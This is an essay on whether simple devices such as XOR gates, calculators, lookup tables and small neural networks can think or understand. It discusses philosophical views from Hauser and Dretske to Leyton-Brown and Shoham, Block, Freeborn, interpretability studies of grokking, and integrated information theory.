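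Boden's argument doesn't apply directly to a bare XOR gate, because there is no program in it. The truth table describes what the gate does, but the gate contains no symbols that make it compute XOR. Some programmable chips do contain such symbols. Their cells have four bits of memory, one for each row of a truth table, and the two inputs select which bit to send out. Storing 0, 1, 1, 0 makes a cell compute XOR, and storing 0, 0, 0, 1 makes it compute AND. The stored bits have consequences for the cell, so by her reasoning the XOR cell has a foothold that the ordinary gate lacks. But the two always give the same output, and it would be strange to say that the cell understands XOR any better.

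Boden would probably not say that a gate understands anything. She denies that even a brain has "full-blooded intentionality", although some of its cells do simple but fairly intelligent jobs, such as detecting edges in an image. XOR gates can do much the same job. If a row of dots is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, applying XOR to each pair of neighbours gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge.

### Does a calculator think?

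Hauser asked about thinking instead of understanding, and chose a much simpler machine than a programmable computer. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, present Hauser's essay, comments on it by the computer scientist William Rapaport, and Hauser's reply, all from a colloquium in 1991. Hauser calls his calculator Cal and argues:

1. Calculating is thinking.
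2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Most people accept both premises and deny the conclusion. The natural objection is that the argument uses "calculates" in two senses, one for people and another for Cal. Hauser considers four things that real calculation might require and Cal might lack: consciousness, autonomy, aboutness and unity. He rejects any requirement that would also exclude people, or would leave us unable to tell whether other people think.

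He rejects consciousness as a criterion for thinking because nobody can check whether anything besides themselves is conscious. This makes consciousness a poor test for thinking, but thinking might still require it. Similarly, gold atoms must have 79 protons, even though people recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about protons.

The complaint that machines "can only do what we tell them" is weaker. Hauser doubts that anyone could show that people are free in a way computers aren't. Rapaport adds that calculators do things their makers never explicitly programmed. For example, many let you raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly, though the manual often doesn't mention this.

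A more promising suggestion is unity, the idea that nothing calculates unless it has many other connected mental abilities. This would exclude Cal and include you. Hauser responds by imagining a laptop, Sparky, with a program that does arithmetic by exactly Cal's procedure. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also do other things. He thinks the same applies to a person who uses that procedure, so if the person adds, so does Cal.

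### Does a calculator even add?

The philosopher Fred Dretske denied that computers add. In his lecture *Machines and the Mental* (1985), which Hauser quotes, he described the fear that if a computer has even the ability to add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he distinguishes what people do with instruments from what the instruments do themselves. He argues that a computer only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. The impulses aren't numerical information for the computer, because they have no relevance to it.

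Dretske in effect treats adding as more like signing a contract than cutting bread. A knife itself cuts the bread when you use it, but a pen doesn't sign the contract, because signing depends on what the marks mean and the pen only makes marks.

Other philosophers use "add" more like "cut". Egan says in *How to Think about Mental Content* that a physical system computes addition if we can map its physical states to numbers so that its causal transitions match sums. A half adder meets this condition with the usual labels. We can easily accept both views, because Egan requires only that a suitable mapping exists, while Dretske wants the numbers to mean something to the machine. They would describe the circuit in the same way and disagree mainly about how much "add" implies.

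Dretske used the example of a police dog that sniffs luggage for marijuana to illustrate what he thought was missing. Beckermann quotes the passage at length in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding Meaning as a Mark of the Mental"). When there is marijuana in a suitcase, a state in the dog's brain makes it wag its tail. That state is a reliable sign of marijuana, so in one sense it means that marijuana is present. But Dretske says this meaning doesn't explain why the dog wags its tail. When he smells marijuana and wags his finger, he says, he does so because of what his internal state means.

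An XOR gate is like the dog in this comparison. Its high output is a reliable sign that its input voltages differ. If we connect the output to a lamp, the lamp lights because the voltage is high, not because of what the high voltage means. Dretske would therefore exclude the gate for the same reason he excludes the calculator and the dog.

Beckermann doubts that people pass Dretske's test. If a sign's meaning by itself made somebody shout "Fire!", that person would have to shout at every sign that means there is a fire, including sentences in languages they had never learnt. He also imagines a dog, Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. One day the owner starts ringing it only when it is raining. The bell now means something else, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that a sign affects behaviour through the meaning someone associates with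 it, and that dogs can learn such associations too. This is a good objection to the way Dretske separates people from dogs, but it gives no reason to think that a calculator or a gate understands anything, since neither learns to associate anything with its signals.

Hauser answers a simpler version of Dretske's view, on which a symbol means something to a system only if it has causal connections with what it stands for. He points out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could write meaningfully about things she had never seen or heard. Nobody can see or hear numbers, so he argues that the most we can demand is an ability to count things, and that the calculator Cal can count key presses and the iterations of its loops. Rapaport denies that a pocket calculator can do this, but he thinks Cal has enough aboutness anyway, because it links the numerals on its buttons and display with structures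 inside it that stand for numbers.

Neither reply would satisfy Dretske. The dog's brain state has a causal connection with marijuana, yet he denies that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase. Even if Cal could count its own key presses, Dretske could say that what the voltages in its counter mean has no effect on how they change other voltages.

### Is thinking like water in a glass?

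Rapaport accepts that Cal calculates but distinguishes two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, to think is to have at least one mental ability. Hauser's argument is then sound but "unastounding", much like the claim that thermostats have beliefs. In the maximal sense, to think is to have all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass the Turing test by conversing like a person. Calculating isn't thinking in this sense, and Cal doesn't think.

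Hauser replies that a difference in amount isn't a difference in meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. He adds that if real thinking meant passing the Turing test, his cat wouldn't think, although she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. He also argues that his conclusion isn't trivial, because Dretske and Searle both refuse to credit calculators with any mental ability.

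He is right about the cat, and Rapaport's maximal sense does seem too demanding. The comparison with water is less convincing. A glass of water counts as water because water is the same stuff in any amount. Thinking may be more like an orchestra. If so, a single ability isn't a small amount of thinking, just as one violinist isn't a small orchestra.

Even if Cal does think, it doesn't follow that it understands anything. Hauser uses "think" as a general term for any of several mental activities, including understanding, doubting, willing and imagining, and having one doesn't guarantee having another. Rapaport describes someone who never learnt to add but has instructions for using a calculator. That person adds by pressing the buttons, yet could truthfully say "I don't know how to add". If a person can add without knowing how, then Cal's adding doesn't prove that it understands addition.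 Rapaport says Cal can't reasonably be said to know what adding is, or what the number 1 is, because it has no full theory of arithmetic and can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers.

### From a calculator down to a wire

Rapaport asks how simple a calculator can get before it stops thinking, even in the minimal sense. Cal Jr. can only add, and MiniCal can only add 2 and 3. He says that to be consistent, Hauser should accept that both think. MicroCal, an example he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a card with the sum "2 + 3 =" on the front and the answer, "5", on the back. NanoCal is a piece of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5". Rapaport is tempted to draw a line somewhere among these cases, perhaps between physical devices that execute programs and static things such as texts and reference books. An XOR gate fits neither category, because it responds to its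 inputs but executes no program.

A half adder can do four sums, while MiniCal can do only one. A single XOR gate gets 1 + 1 wrong in ordinary arithmetic, but it adds correctly in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. An AND gate correctly multiplies any two one-digit binary numbers in ordinary arithmetic. A plain wire multiplies its input by 1, so if giving the right answers is enough for calculating, and calculating is thinking, then a wire thinks.

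Hauser can avoid this result because he says it is enough that Cal follows a procedure a person could carry out by hand, and that the person would be calculating by doing so. A person doing the XOR gate's job, say by pressing a button whenever two lamps differed, would be comparing lamps and wouldn't need to know any arithmetic.

But in his reply to Rapaport, Hauser defines thinking as having some mental properties, and his examples include detecting as well as calculating. By that definition, an XOR gate might think simply because it detects differences, and a smoke alarm because it detects smoke. Hauser would have to accept this or say that detecting takes more than responding reliably.

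## Does giving every right answer amount to understanding?

Everyone who argued about Hauser's calculator accepted that it gets its sums right, but they disagreed about what else, if anything, a machine needs. In *Understanding Understanding*, the computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) argue that a machine needs nothing else if it answers enough questions well enough, so an XOR gate understands XOR by their definition.

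### A pass mark for understanding

Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic or Buddhism. They represent a subject by a set of questions, a probability of asking each one, a set of possible answers and a score between 0 and 1 for each answer to each question. They call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

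1. Its average score is at least as high as a pass mark, for example 0.7.
2. The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is very low, for example below 0.001.

"I don't know" is a possible answer. It might score 0 if the question is 1 + 1, but it scores well if nobody knows the answer.

To apply this to XOR, we can take the four input pairs as the questions, ask each with probability ¼, and give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

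| Device | Right answers | Average score | Probability of a ridiculous answer | Understands XOR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR gate | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| OR gate | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| XOR gate with one input stuck at 0 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

The OR gate shows why the definition needs its second condition, that no answer be ridiculous. OR gives the same output as XOR on three of the four inputs, so it averages 0.75, which is above the pass mark. But if a wrong answer scored 0.1 instead of 0, the OR gate would average 0.775 and none of its answers would count as ridiculous, so by this definition it would understand XOR too.

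Four questions are enough to test an XOR gate on every possible input, but nobody can ask every question about a larger subject. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that about 1,000 random questions are often enough to judge a system's average score, but that checking for ridiculous answers often takes about 10,000. If a system gives no ridiculous answers in 1,000 questions, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate of such answers is below about 0.003. After 10,000 questions without one, that limit is about 0.0003.

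### Are natural subjects ever small?

In reply to this example, Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that any set of questions could define a subject, but say their framework is useful for conceptually natural subjects, and that "natural domains are never small".

This remark isn't part of the definition, and adding it as a third condition wouldn't help much, because simple devices can also handle large sets of questions. A parity circuit with 64 inputs correctly answers all of its roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example of a large set is the questions formed by picking two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four operations of arithmetic. A pocket calculator would do very well on those, if we allow for rounding.

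They also require a subject to include natural rephrasings of its questions. The gate can't answer "Do these two digits differ?" in English, but neither can a pupil who speaks only Finnish, and she may understand the subject perfectly well. We have to put the questions in a form the candidate can take in, which for the gate is a pair of voltages.

A better version of their reply is that the four rows are only a small part of any natural subject that contains them. Someone who understands difference can also say whether two things are the same, find the odd one out among five, and explain why two apparently different things are alike. The gate can do none of this, so it fails if the subject is difference in general. This seems right, but it means the verdict depends mostly on the choice of subject, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham take as given.

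They concluded in 2024 that language models couldn't be said to understand any nontrivial subject. Their example was a ChatGPT session from November 2023. They told it that event B took place during event A, and that event C began after A began and ended before B ended. They then asked whether B or C began first. The information doesn't settle it, but ChatGPT answered B, then switched to C when they asked if it was sure. Their conclusion was about the models of the time, a year before the Mathematical Olympiad results of 2025. Under this definition, a model whose answers improve enough comes to understand, whatever is going on inside it.

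Leyton-Brown and Shoham ignore a system's inner workings on principle. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept. If all of a system's behaviour fits the claim that it understands, they see no further question about whether it really does.

However, they do use inner workings as evidence. If a system explains an answer by giving the procedure it used, such as a program or a lookup table, they give it credit for every other question the procedure covers. So a system that explains how it multiplies doesn't have to do thousands of multiplications to convince us. This works only if the system really used that procedure and would use it again, and they state both as assumptions.

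### A list of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued that good answers are not enough for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. The definition he attacked is much like Leyton-Brown and Shoham's, since it equates intelligence in conversation with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines programmers who list every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and who store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a string that begins with it and prints that string's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a string that begins with those three sentences and prints its fourth, and so on for the rest of the hour.

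The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but this is no evidence that he is a genius.

Block says that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He wishes he could say more about what that richness is, but he doesn't think he needs to. If somebody's definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a definition of our own. This is the same counterexample argument, applied to a table instead of a gate. But Searle merely asserted that adding machines have no beliefs, while Block argues that his machine isn't intelligent because its answers only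 echo other people's.

This reason also applies to an XOR gate, whose designer knew all four answers in advance. It doesn't apply to the 64-input parity circuit, because nobody has thought about most of its possible inputs. If echoing were the only reason to deny that a circuit understands, we would have to say that the gate doesn't understand but that a circuit made of 63 copies of it does.

Block's table would be too large to build. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated its size. If the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time, using mostly common words, there are about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. For about 50 exchanges, the table would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries. Even if each entry took up one cubic Planck length, which is far smaller than a proton, the table would not fit in the observable universe, whose volume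 is about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths.

Whether this matters depends on what we want from the definition. If we want to judge real systems, an hour of good conversation is good evidence of something more than a table, since the system is certainly not using one. But Block was objecting to a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that claim should hold even for machines that nobody can build. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could accept that his machine understands one-hour conversations, but they would have to add that it understands nothing about two-hour ones, since its table has no replies after the first hour.

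### A room for adding numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Levesque moved the argument from conversation to arithmetic. A man who can't add sits in a room with a book. People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back the sum of each list.

Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until he reaches an entry, which he copies out. Levesque thinks it is uncontroversial that the man isn't adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even with Levesque's generous figure of 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe (the usual estimate is about 10⁸⁰), every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A smaller table wouldn't help, because one with 10²⁰ entries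 would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

Book B is a pamphlet containing a 100-entry table of single-digit sums and procedures for using it to add longer numbers. To add 6 to 15, for example, the man looks up 6 and 5 and gets 11. He writes the right-hand 1 as the last digit of the answer and carries the other 1. He then looks up the carried 1 with the 1 from 15 and gets 2, so the answer is 21. For longer numbers, he repeats these steps column by column from right to left. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add.

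Levesque notes that in binary, a table with two rows and two columns would be enough. Its four entries, 00, 01, 01 and 10, are the outputs of a half adder.

Levesque also considers a table of the sums of any two ten-digit numbers. It needs 10²⁰ entries, which was at the limit of what anyone could build when he wrote. He says that a man who memorised the sums and only recalled them still wouldn't know how to add. But if the man used the table to find the total of a list of twenty numbers, he would be adding, with ten-digit blocks in place of digits. We say that someone can add when he has a method that would also work for longer lists and larger numbers.

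This gives us a reason other than size to exclude the XOR gate. The gate gives part of an entry in the smallest possible addition table in one step, and that step doesn't show how to add longer numbers. Likewise, when the man with 10²⁰ memorised sums recalls one of them, his recall doesn't show how to add numbers longer than those he memorised.

Knowing how to add may not amount to understanding addition. Levesque says the man with Book B may never have heard of addition and may not realise that he is doing anything with numbers. Levesque's main interest is Searle's Chinese room, and he argues that any rule book that could really exist would teach the man Chinese. He bases this on the claim that every feasible method of summing the twenty numbers would count as addition, which is plausible, but he doesn't prove it.

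### When is a rule shorter than a table?

The smallest machine that computes parity is a single XOR gate, which takes two bits. We can extend it to any number of bits by adding one XOR gate per extra bit and feeding it that bit and the previous gate's output. With the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, the three gates output 1, 0 and 1 in turn. The final 1 is right because three of the bits are 1s, and three is odd.

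To compare a lookup table with a circuit fairly, we can measure both in bits. The table needs a row for every combination of input bits, and each row stores one bit. A description of the circuit lists, for each gate, which of the sixteen functions of two bits it computes and which two wires feed it. Specifying the function takes 4 bits. With 20 inputs, there are fewer than 64 wires, so identifying each wire takes 6 bits. Each gate therefore takes 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 bits, and 19 gates take 304. With 64 inputs, identifying each wire takes 7 bits, and the whole circuit takes 1,134.

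| Inputs | Rows in the table (one bit each) | XOR gates | Bits to describe the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 19 | 304 |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 63 | 1,134 |

A table for 64 inputs would fill about 2.3 million terabytes, while the description of the circuit fits in a text message.

With two inputs, only one wiring is possible, so we just have to name the function. There are sixteen to choose from, and log₂(16) = 4, so the name takes four bits, as many as the table. The table can itself serve as the name. The outputs of XOR are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and 0110 is the binary number 6, so we can call XOR "function 6". Since the name and the table are the same four bits, we can't use length to decide whether a gate embodies a rule or a list of answers.

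We could make up a code that gives XOR a one-bit name, but then at least one other function would need five bits or more, and we would have chosen XOR only because we wanted it to have a short name. With 20 inputs, the difference does tell us something about parity. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions of 20 bits, and at most 2³⁰⁴ of them can have a description exactly 304 bits long. Parity is one of the very few that have such a short description in terms of simple gates.

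There are also many machines between the circuit and the table. We can divide 20 bits into equal groups, look up the parity of each group and combine the results with XOR gates:

| Bits in each group | Rows in the table | Look-ups | XOR gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0 |

Programmers often speed up a program by working out some answers in advance and storing them. McDermott uses this practice to argue against Block. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, we could generate Block's table from it automatically, without a team of writers to think of the replies. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the program, with "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". He concludes that we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

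The parity machines support McDermott to some extent, because the series has no obvious point where a rule turns into a list of answers. But the last machine, unlike the others, combines nothing when we give it a question, because all the combining took place when somebody compiled the table. Rapaport's card for 2 + 3 is a table with one row, and it doesn't calculate even if a calculator produced the answer on its back. McDermott assumes that an optimisation that preserves a program's answers also preserves its intelligence, and Block denies this.

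### Freeborn's four conditions

The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the difference between rules and tables to define what he calls systematic understanding. A system understands a property of some target, such as the shape of a planet's orbit, if it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
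2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. "Bridge principles" connect the model to the target. These are stable links such as sensors or fixed rules for coding inputs.
4. The system can use the model to derive, at least approximately, facts about the property.

He explains memorising in terms of length. Let D be some data and H a hypothesis about them. L(D) is the number of bits it takes to list the data outright, L(H) is the number it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number it takes to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

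L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Freeborn treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because a system can also compress accidental features of the examples it was given. On his account, understanding comes in degrees, with pure memorising at the bottom.

Parity with 20 inputs passes this test easily. The circuit takes 304 bits to describe and leaves nothing out, and 304 + 0 < 1,048,576. XOR fails because 4 + 0 is not less than 4.

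Freeborn compares the length of a description with the number of *distinct* examples, and XOR has only four, however many times we use the gate. If we feed it 1,000 random pairs, listing the outputs takes 1,000 bits, while stating the rule that produces them takes only 4. But a four-row table also takes 4 bits and produces the same outputs.

Freeborn also suggests testing robustness by changing features that shouldn't affect the answer and checking that the answer stays the same. For parity, we could shuffle the bits. A system that has memorised only some of the rows will often fail, because shuffling may produce a row it has never seen. An XOR gate passes, since swapping its inputs doesn't affect its output, but so does a four-row table. The complete table for 20 bits also passes, although it compresses nothing. He calls robustness a necessary condition for not memorising, and the complete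 tables show that it isn't sufficient.

### What would a gate be modelling?

The gate also does not clearly meet Freeborn's other conditions. They require a target, and it is hard to say what a bare gate's target would be.

If the target is the function XOR, something has to connect the gate's voltages to 0 and 1, and only an engineer's labels do that. Freeborn counts bridge principles as part of a system only if they operate automatically and nobody supplies them from outside, so labels in a manual don't qualify. If the target is the pair of input voltages, the gate's output does depend reliably on whether they differ. But Freeborn also requires the system to use such links to make predictions or guide action, and a bare gate does nothing with its output.

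We can fix this by connecting the gate to a sensor on each of two doors and a buzzer that sounds when exactly one door is open. The device now has a target (the doors), a property (whether exactly one is open), bridge principles (the sensors) and a fixed procedure for getting from the target to the property. It plausibly meets three of the four conditions, but it still doesn't meet the second, since its rule is no shorter than a table.

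But suppose 19 XOR gates sound the buzzer when an odd number of 20 doors are open. The circuit is far shorter than a table. Its structure also matches that of the target, because the parity of the open doors in a two-floor building is the XOR of the parities on each floor, and the gates combine in the same way. Freeborn says that this kind of match gives a system "structural understanding". It seems to follow that the 19 gates and their sensors systematically understand whether the number of open doors is odd.

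Freeborn could accept this. He calls his account deliberately "thin", says he isn't analysing the ordinary word, and doesn't claim that his conditions are enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. But then meeting those conditions shows only that a large neural network has something in common with a door alarm. He could instead require the system to have learned its model, though none of his four conditions mentions learning.

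He also leaves the question of meaning open. He assumes that physical states can be about things because of their role in prediction and action, and he lists several theories that would make this true but doesn't choose between them. Searle would reject the assumption, so he would also reject the claim about the 20 doors, no matter how much the circuit compressed.

### A small network that computes XOR

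Engineers design logic gates, but a neural network gets its rule from training. Each of the network's simple units multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs.

A single unit can't compute XOR if it switches on only when the weighted sum of its two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, exceeds a threshold t. The unit must stay off for 0, 0, so t is at least 0. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on for 1, 1, when it should stay off.

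Two "hidden" units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. Each passes on its total if the total is positive and gives 0 otherwise, which we can write as max(0, total). These weights work:

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Hidden unit A: max(0, x₁ + x₂) | Hidden unit B: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output: A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

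Unit A counts the 1s in the input, and unit B responds only when there are two. The output is A minus twice B, so two 1s give 0. If we disable unit B, the network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are the sums of its inputs.

Other weights give the same four answers through a different computation. We could replace the hidden units with max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) and add their outputs. This network measures how far apart its inputs are, while the one in the table counts how many are 1. Testing them on 0s and 1s can't distinguish them, but if both inputs are ½, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

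Block said that two gates with the same truth table count as the same computing device. These networks have the same truth table, yet we can explain how each one works and how they differ. If either has anything to do with understanding difference, it is presumably the one that gives 0 whenever its inputs are equal. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could reply that we found this out by asking one more question, so behaviour is still enough to judge understanding. But that question isn't about XOR, which is defined only for 0 and 1, and we knew to ask it because we had looked at the weights.

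### From memorising to a rule

We can't test whether a network has learned XOR in the usual way, by holding back some examples during training and testing it on those. If we hold back the row for 1, 1, the other three rows fit OR just as well as XOR, so a network that answers 1 is giving an answer consistent with every example it was trained on.

It does work for a larger version of the same problem. XOR is addition modulo 2, which means adding the inputs, dividing by 2 and keeping the remainder. Freeborn trained a network on addition modulo 113, where 110 + 5 is 2 because 115 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 2. He used 60% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing.

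The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for many more training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this "grokking". Freeborn also found that the scores the network gave to possible answers had come to follow a simple pattern that depended on the sum of the two inputs, as one would expect if it had learned the rule.

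The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a similar network adds numbers. The network represents each number as a turn around a circle with 113 steps. To add 55 and 71, it turns 55 steps and then 71 more, which takes it once around the circle and on to step 13, the right answer. It computes these turns with sines and cosines, using the standard formulas for adding angles.

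The network chooses an answer by scoring each candidate with a cosine, which is 1 for the right answer. A single cosine barely separates the right answer from its neighbours, because a candidate one step out still scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turns 20 times as fast, for example, a candidate one step out would score only about 0.44. Fast circles also give high scores to some candidates far from the right answer, but the other circles give those candidates low scores.

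The same method would work for XOR. With only two steps on the circle, adding 1 is half a turn, and two half turns bring us back to 0.

Nanda and colleagues also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that it first memorised its examples, then formed the circuit for the rule while still keeping the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Grokking happened only when training included a penalty on large weights, which pushed the network towards simpler solutions.

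Leyton-Brown and Shoham can explain part of this without looking inside the network. Tested on all 12,769 pairs, a network that has memorised 60% of them and guesses the rest scores about 0.604, which is below the pass mark they give as an example. The network therefore fails before grokking and passes afterwards. But a complete table of 12,769 answers also passes, and unlike Levesque's Book A it would fit easily on a cheap chip. We can expose a table by asking questions it doesn't contain, but only if the table is incomplete.

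Larger models mix the two approaches. Beckmann and Queloz report that when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92 while others compute its last digit, and together they give 95. They call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which also includes memorised text and crude shortcuts. Whether such a model understands addition may therefore depend on which mechanism produced a particular answer.

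### Has the small network grasped a principle?

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three kinds of it in language models. The network in the last column is the one with hidden units A and B.

| Kind of understanding | What the model does | Their example | The counting network for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Brings different appearances of one thing under a single internal feature | A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures | Produces the same hidden values for 0, 1 and 1, 0 |
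| State-of-the-world | Connects features into facts, and sometimes keeps them up to date | A model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the board | Stores no facts |
| Principled | Replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit for the rule that connects them | The network for addition modulo 113 | Unclear |

They count a feature as conceptual understanding only if it responds to the right things and also affects what the model does. When researchers forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The hidden units in the XOR network pass this test too, since disabling unit B makes the network add. But the bridge feature brings together an open-ended range of descriptions and images, while unit A brings together only two pairs of digits.

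Principled understanding is harder to rule out. Beckmann and Queloz say that a model has it when it discovers and implements a procedure that gives the right output for an entire class of inputs, instead of memorising the cases. The XOR network follows a procedure that gives the right output for the entire class of two-bit inputs. If a network that adds modulo 113 by turning around a circle is said to grasp the principle of that addition, it isn't obvious why a network that counts 1s doesn't grasp the principle of addition modulo 2.

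Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a general procedure isn't always a principle. They say this about "induction heads", circuits that complete repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, an induction head can help the model predict "Jordan" the next time it reaches "Michael". The same circuit works for any pair of words, but they deny that it amounts to principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts. This reply doesn't exclude the XOR network, though, because its four cases are all the facts there are about addition modulo 2, and its procedure connects them.

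Beckmann and Queloz could also emphasise the word "discovers". We chose the weights in the table by hand, so the network discovered nothing, and neither did the gate. But training could produce the same weights, and then only one of two identical networks would understand. Beckmann and Queloz might accept this, since they are sympathetic to the view that a state's history of selection can give it the function of representing something. They can't object that the XOR network has stopped learning, because the network for addition modulo 113 is also frozen once training ends. They say that network has "crystallized" understanding, as opposed to the "fluid" kind that can find new principles for a new sort of problem.

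Their best reply is that the XOR network's procedure has no advantage over memorising the answers. They value principles because one principle can replace a large collection of memorised cases and supply answers to new ones. The circuit for addition modulo 113 does both. The XOR network uses nine numbers (six weights and three constants, two of them zero) to reproduce four bits that it could have stored instead, and there are no new cases for it to answer. This reply would rule out understanding in both the network and the gate, for the same reason that XOR fails Freeborn's inequality.

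Suppose we trained a network on half of the 1,048,576 cases of 20-bit parity, and it learned to answer the other half correctly by applying XOR 19 times. It would have replaced a huge collection of cases with a short rule and used that rule on new ones. Given their reply, Beckmann and Queloz would then have good reason to say that the network grasped a principle, even though a gate can carry out each of the 19 steps without grasping anything.

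## What happened when a theory implied that a grid of XOR gates is conscious?

The best-known dispute about the mental life of XOR circuits concerns consciousness. In 2014 Scott Aaronson argued that integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, implies that some large networks of simple logic gates are far more conscious than people. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, replied that even a square grid of XOR gates is conscious. Neither claimed that the grid understands anything. But Aaronson assumed that a judgment about a trivial circuit can refute a theory. Anyone who rejects an account of understanding because it implies that an XOR gate understands something makes the same assumption.

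### What the theory measures

The theory starts from features that every experience seems to have. One such feature, according to Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, is that an experience is unified. Seeing a red triangle is not the same as seeing a colourless triangle plus a red patch with no shape. They argue that a physical system can have such an experience only if its parts affect one another so that the whole constrains its own past and future states more than the parts do separately. Φ (phi) measures this difference. According to the theory, a set of parts is conscious if its Φ is above zero and higher than that of any set that overlaps with it, and the higher its Φ, the more conscious it is.

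Their example is a circuit with an OR gate, an AND gate and an XOR gate, each of which takes its inputs from the other two. All three gates update at the same time. The table shows what each state leads to, with the values of Φ from Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*:

| Present state (OR, AND, XOR) | Next state | Φ in the present state |
|---|---|---|
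| 000 | 000 | 0.667 |
| 001 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 010 | 101 | 1 |
| 011 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 001 | 1.917 |
| 101 | 111 | 1.817 |
| 110 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 111 | 110 | 0.667 |

Oizumi and colleagues analyse the state 100, in which only the OR gate is on. The circuit must have been in state 001 or 110 a moment earlier, and it will be in state 001 next. To calculate Φ, we divide the circuit in two, replace the signals going from one part to the other with random noise, and measure how much of this causal structure disappears. We repeat this for every possible cut, and Φ is the smallest loss.

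Here the least damaging cut stops the OR and AND gates from influencing the XOR gate. The three gates form seven groups: three single gates, three pairs and the whole trio. Before the cut, six of these groups constrain the circuit's past and future in a way that their parts do not. After it, only the OR gate and the AND gate still do, each by itself. In *PyPhi*, Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) describe software that does this calculation and confirm that Φ is 1.92. So according to the theory, these three gates are slightly conscious. If we leave them alone, they alternate between the states 100 and 001, and the trio's Φ alternates between 1.92 and 0.25.

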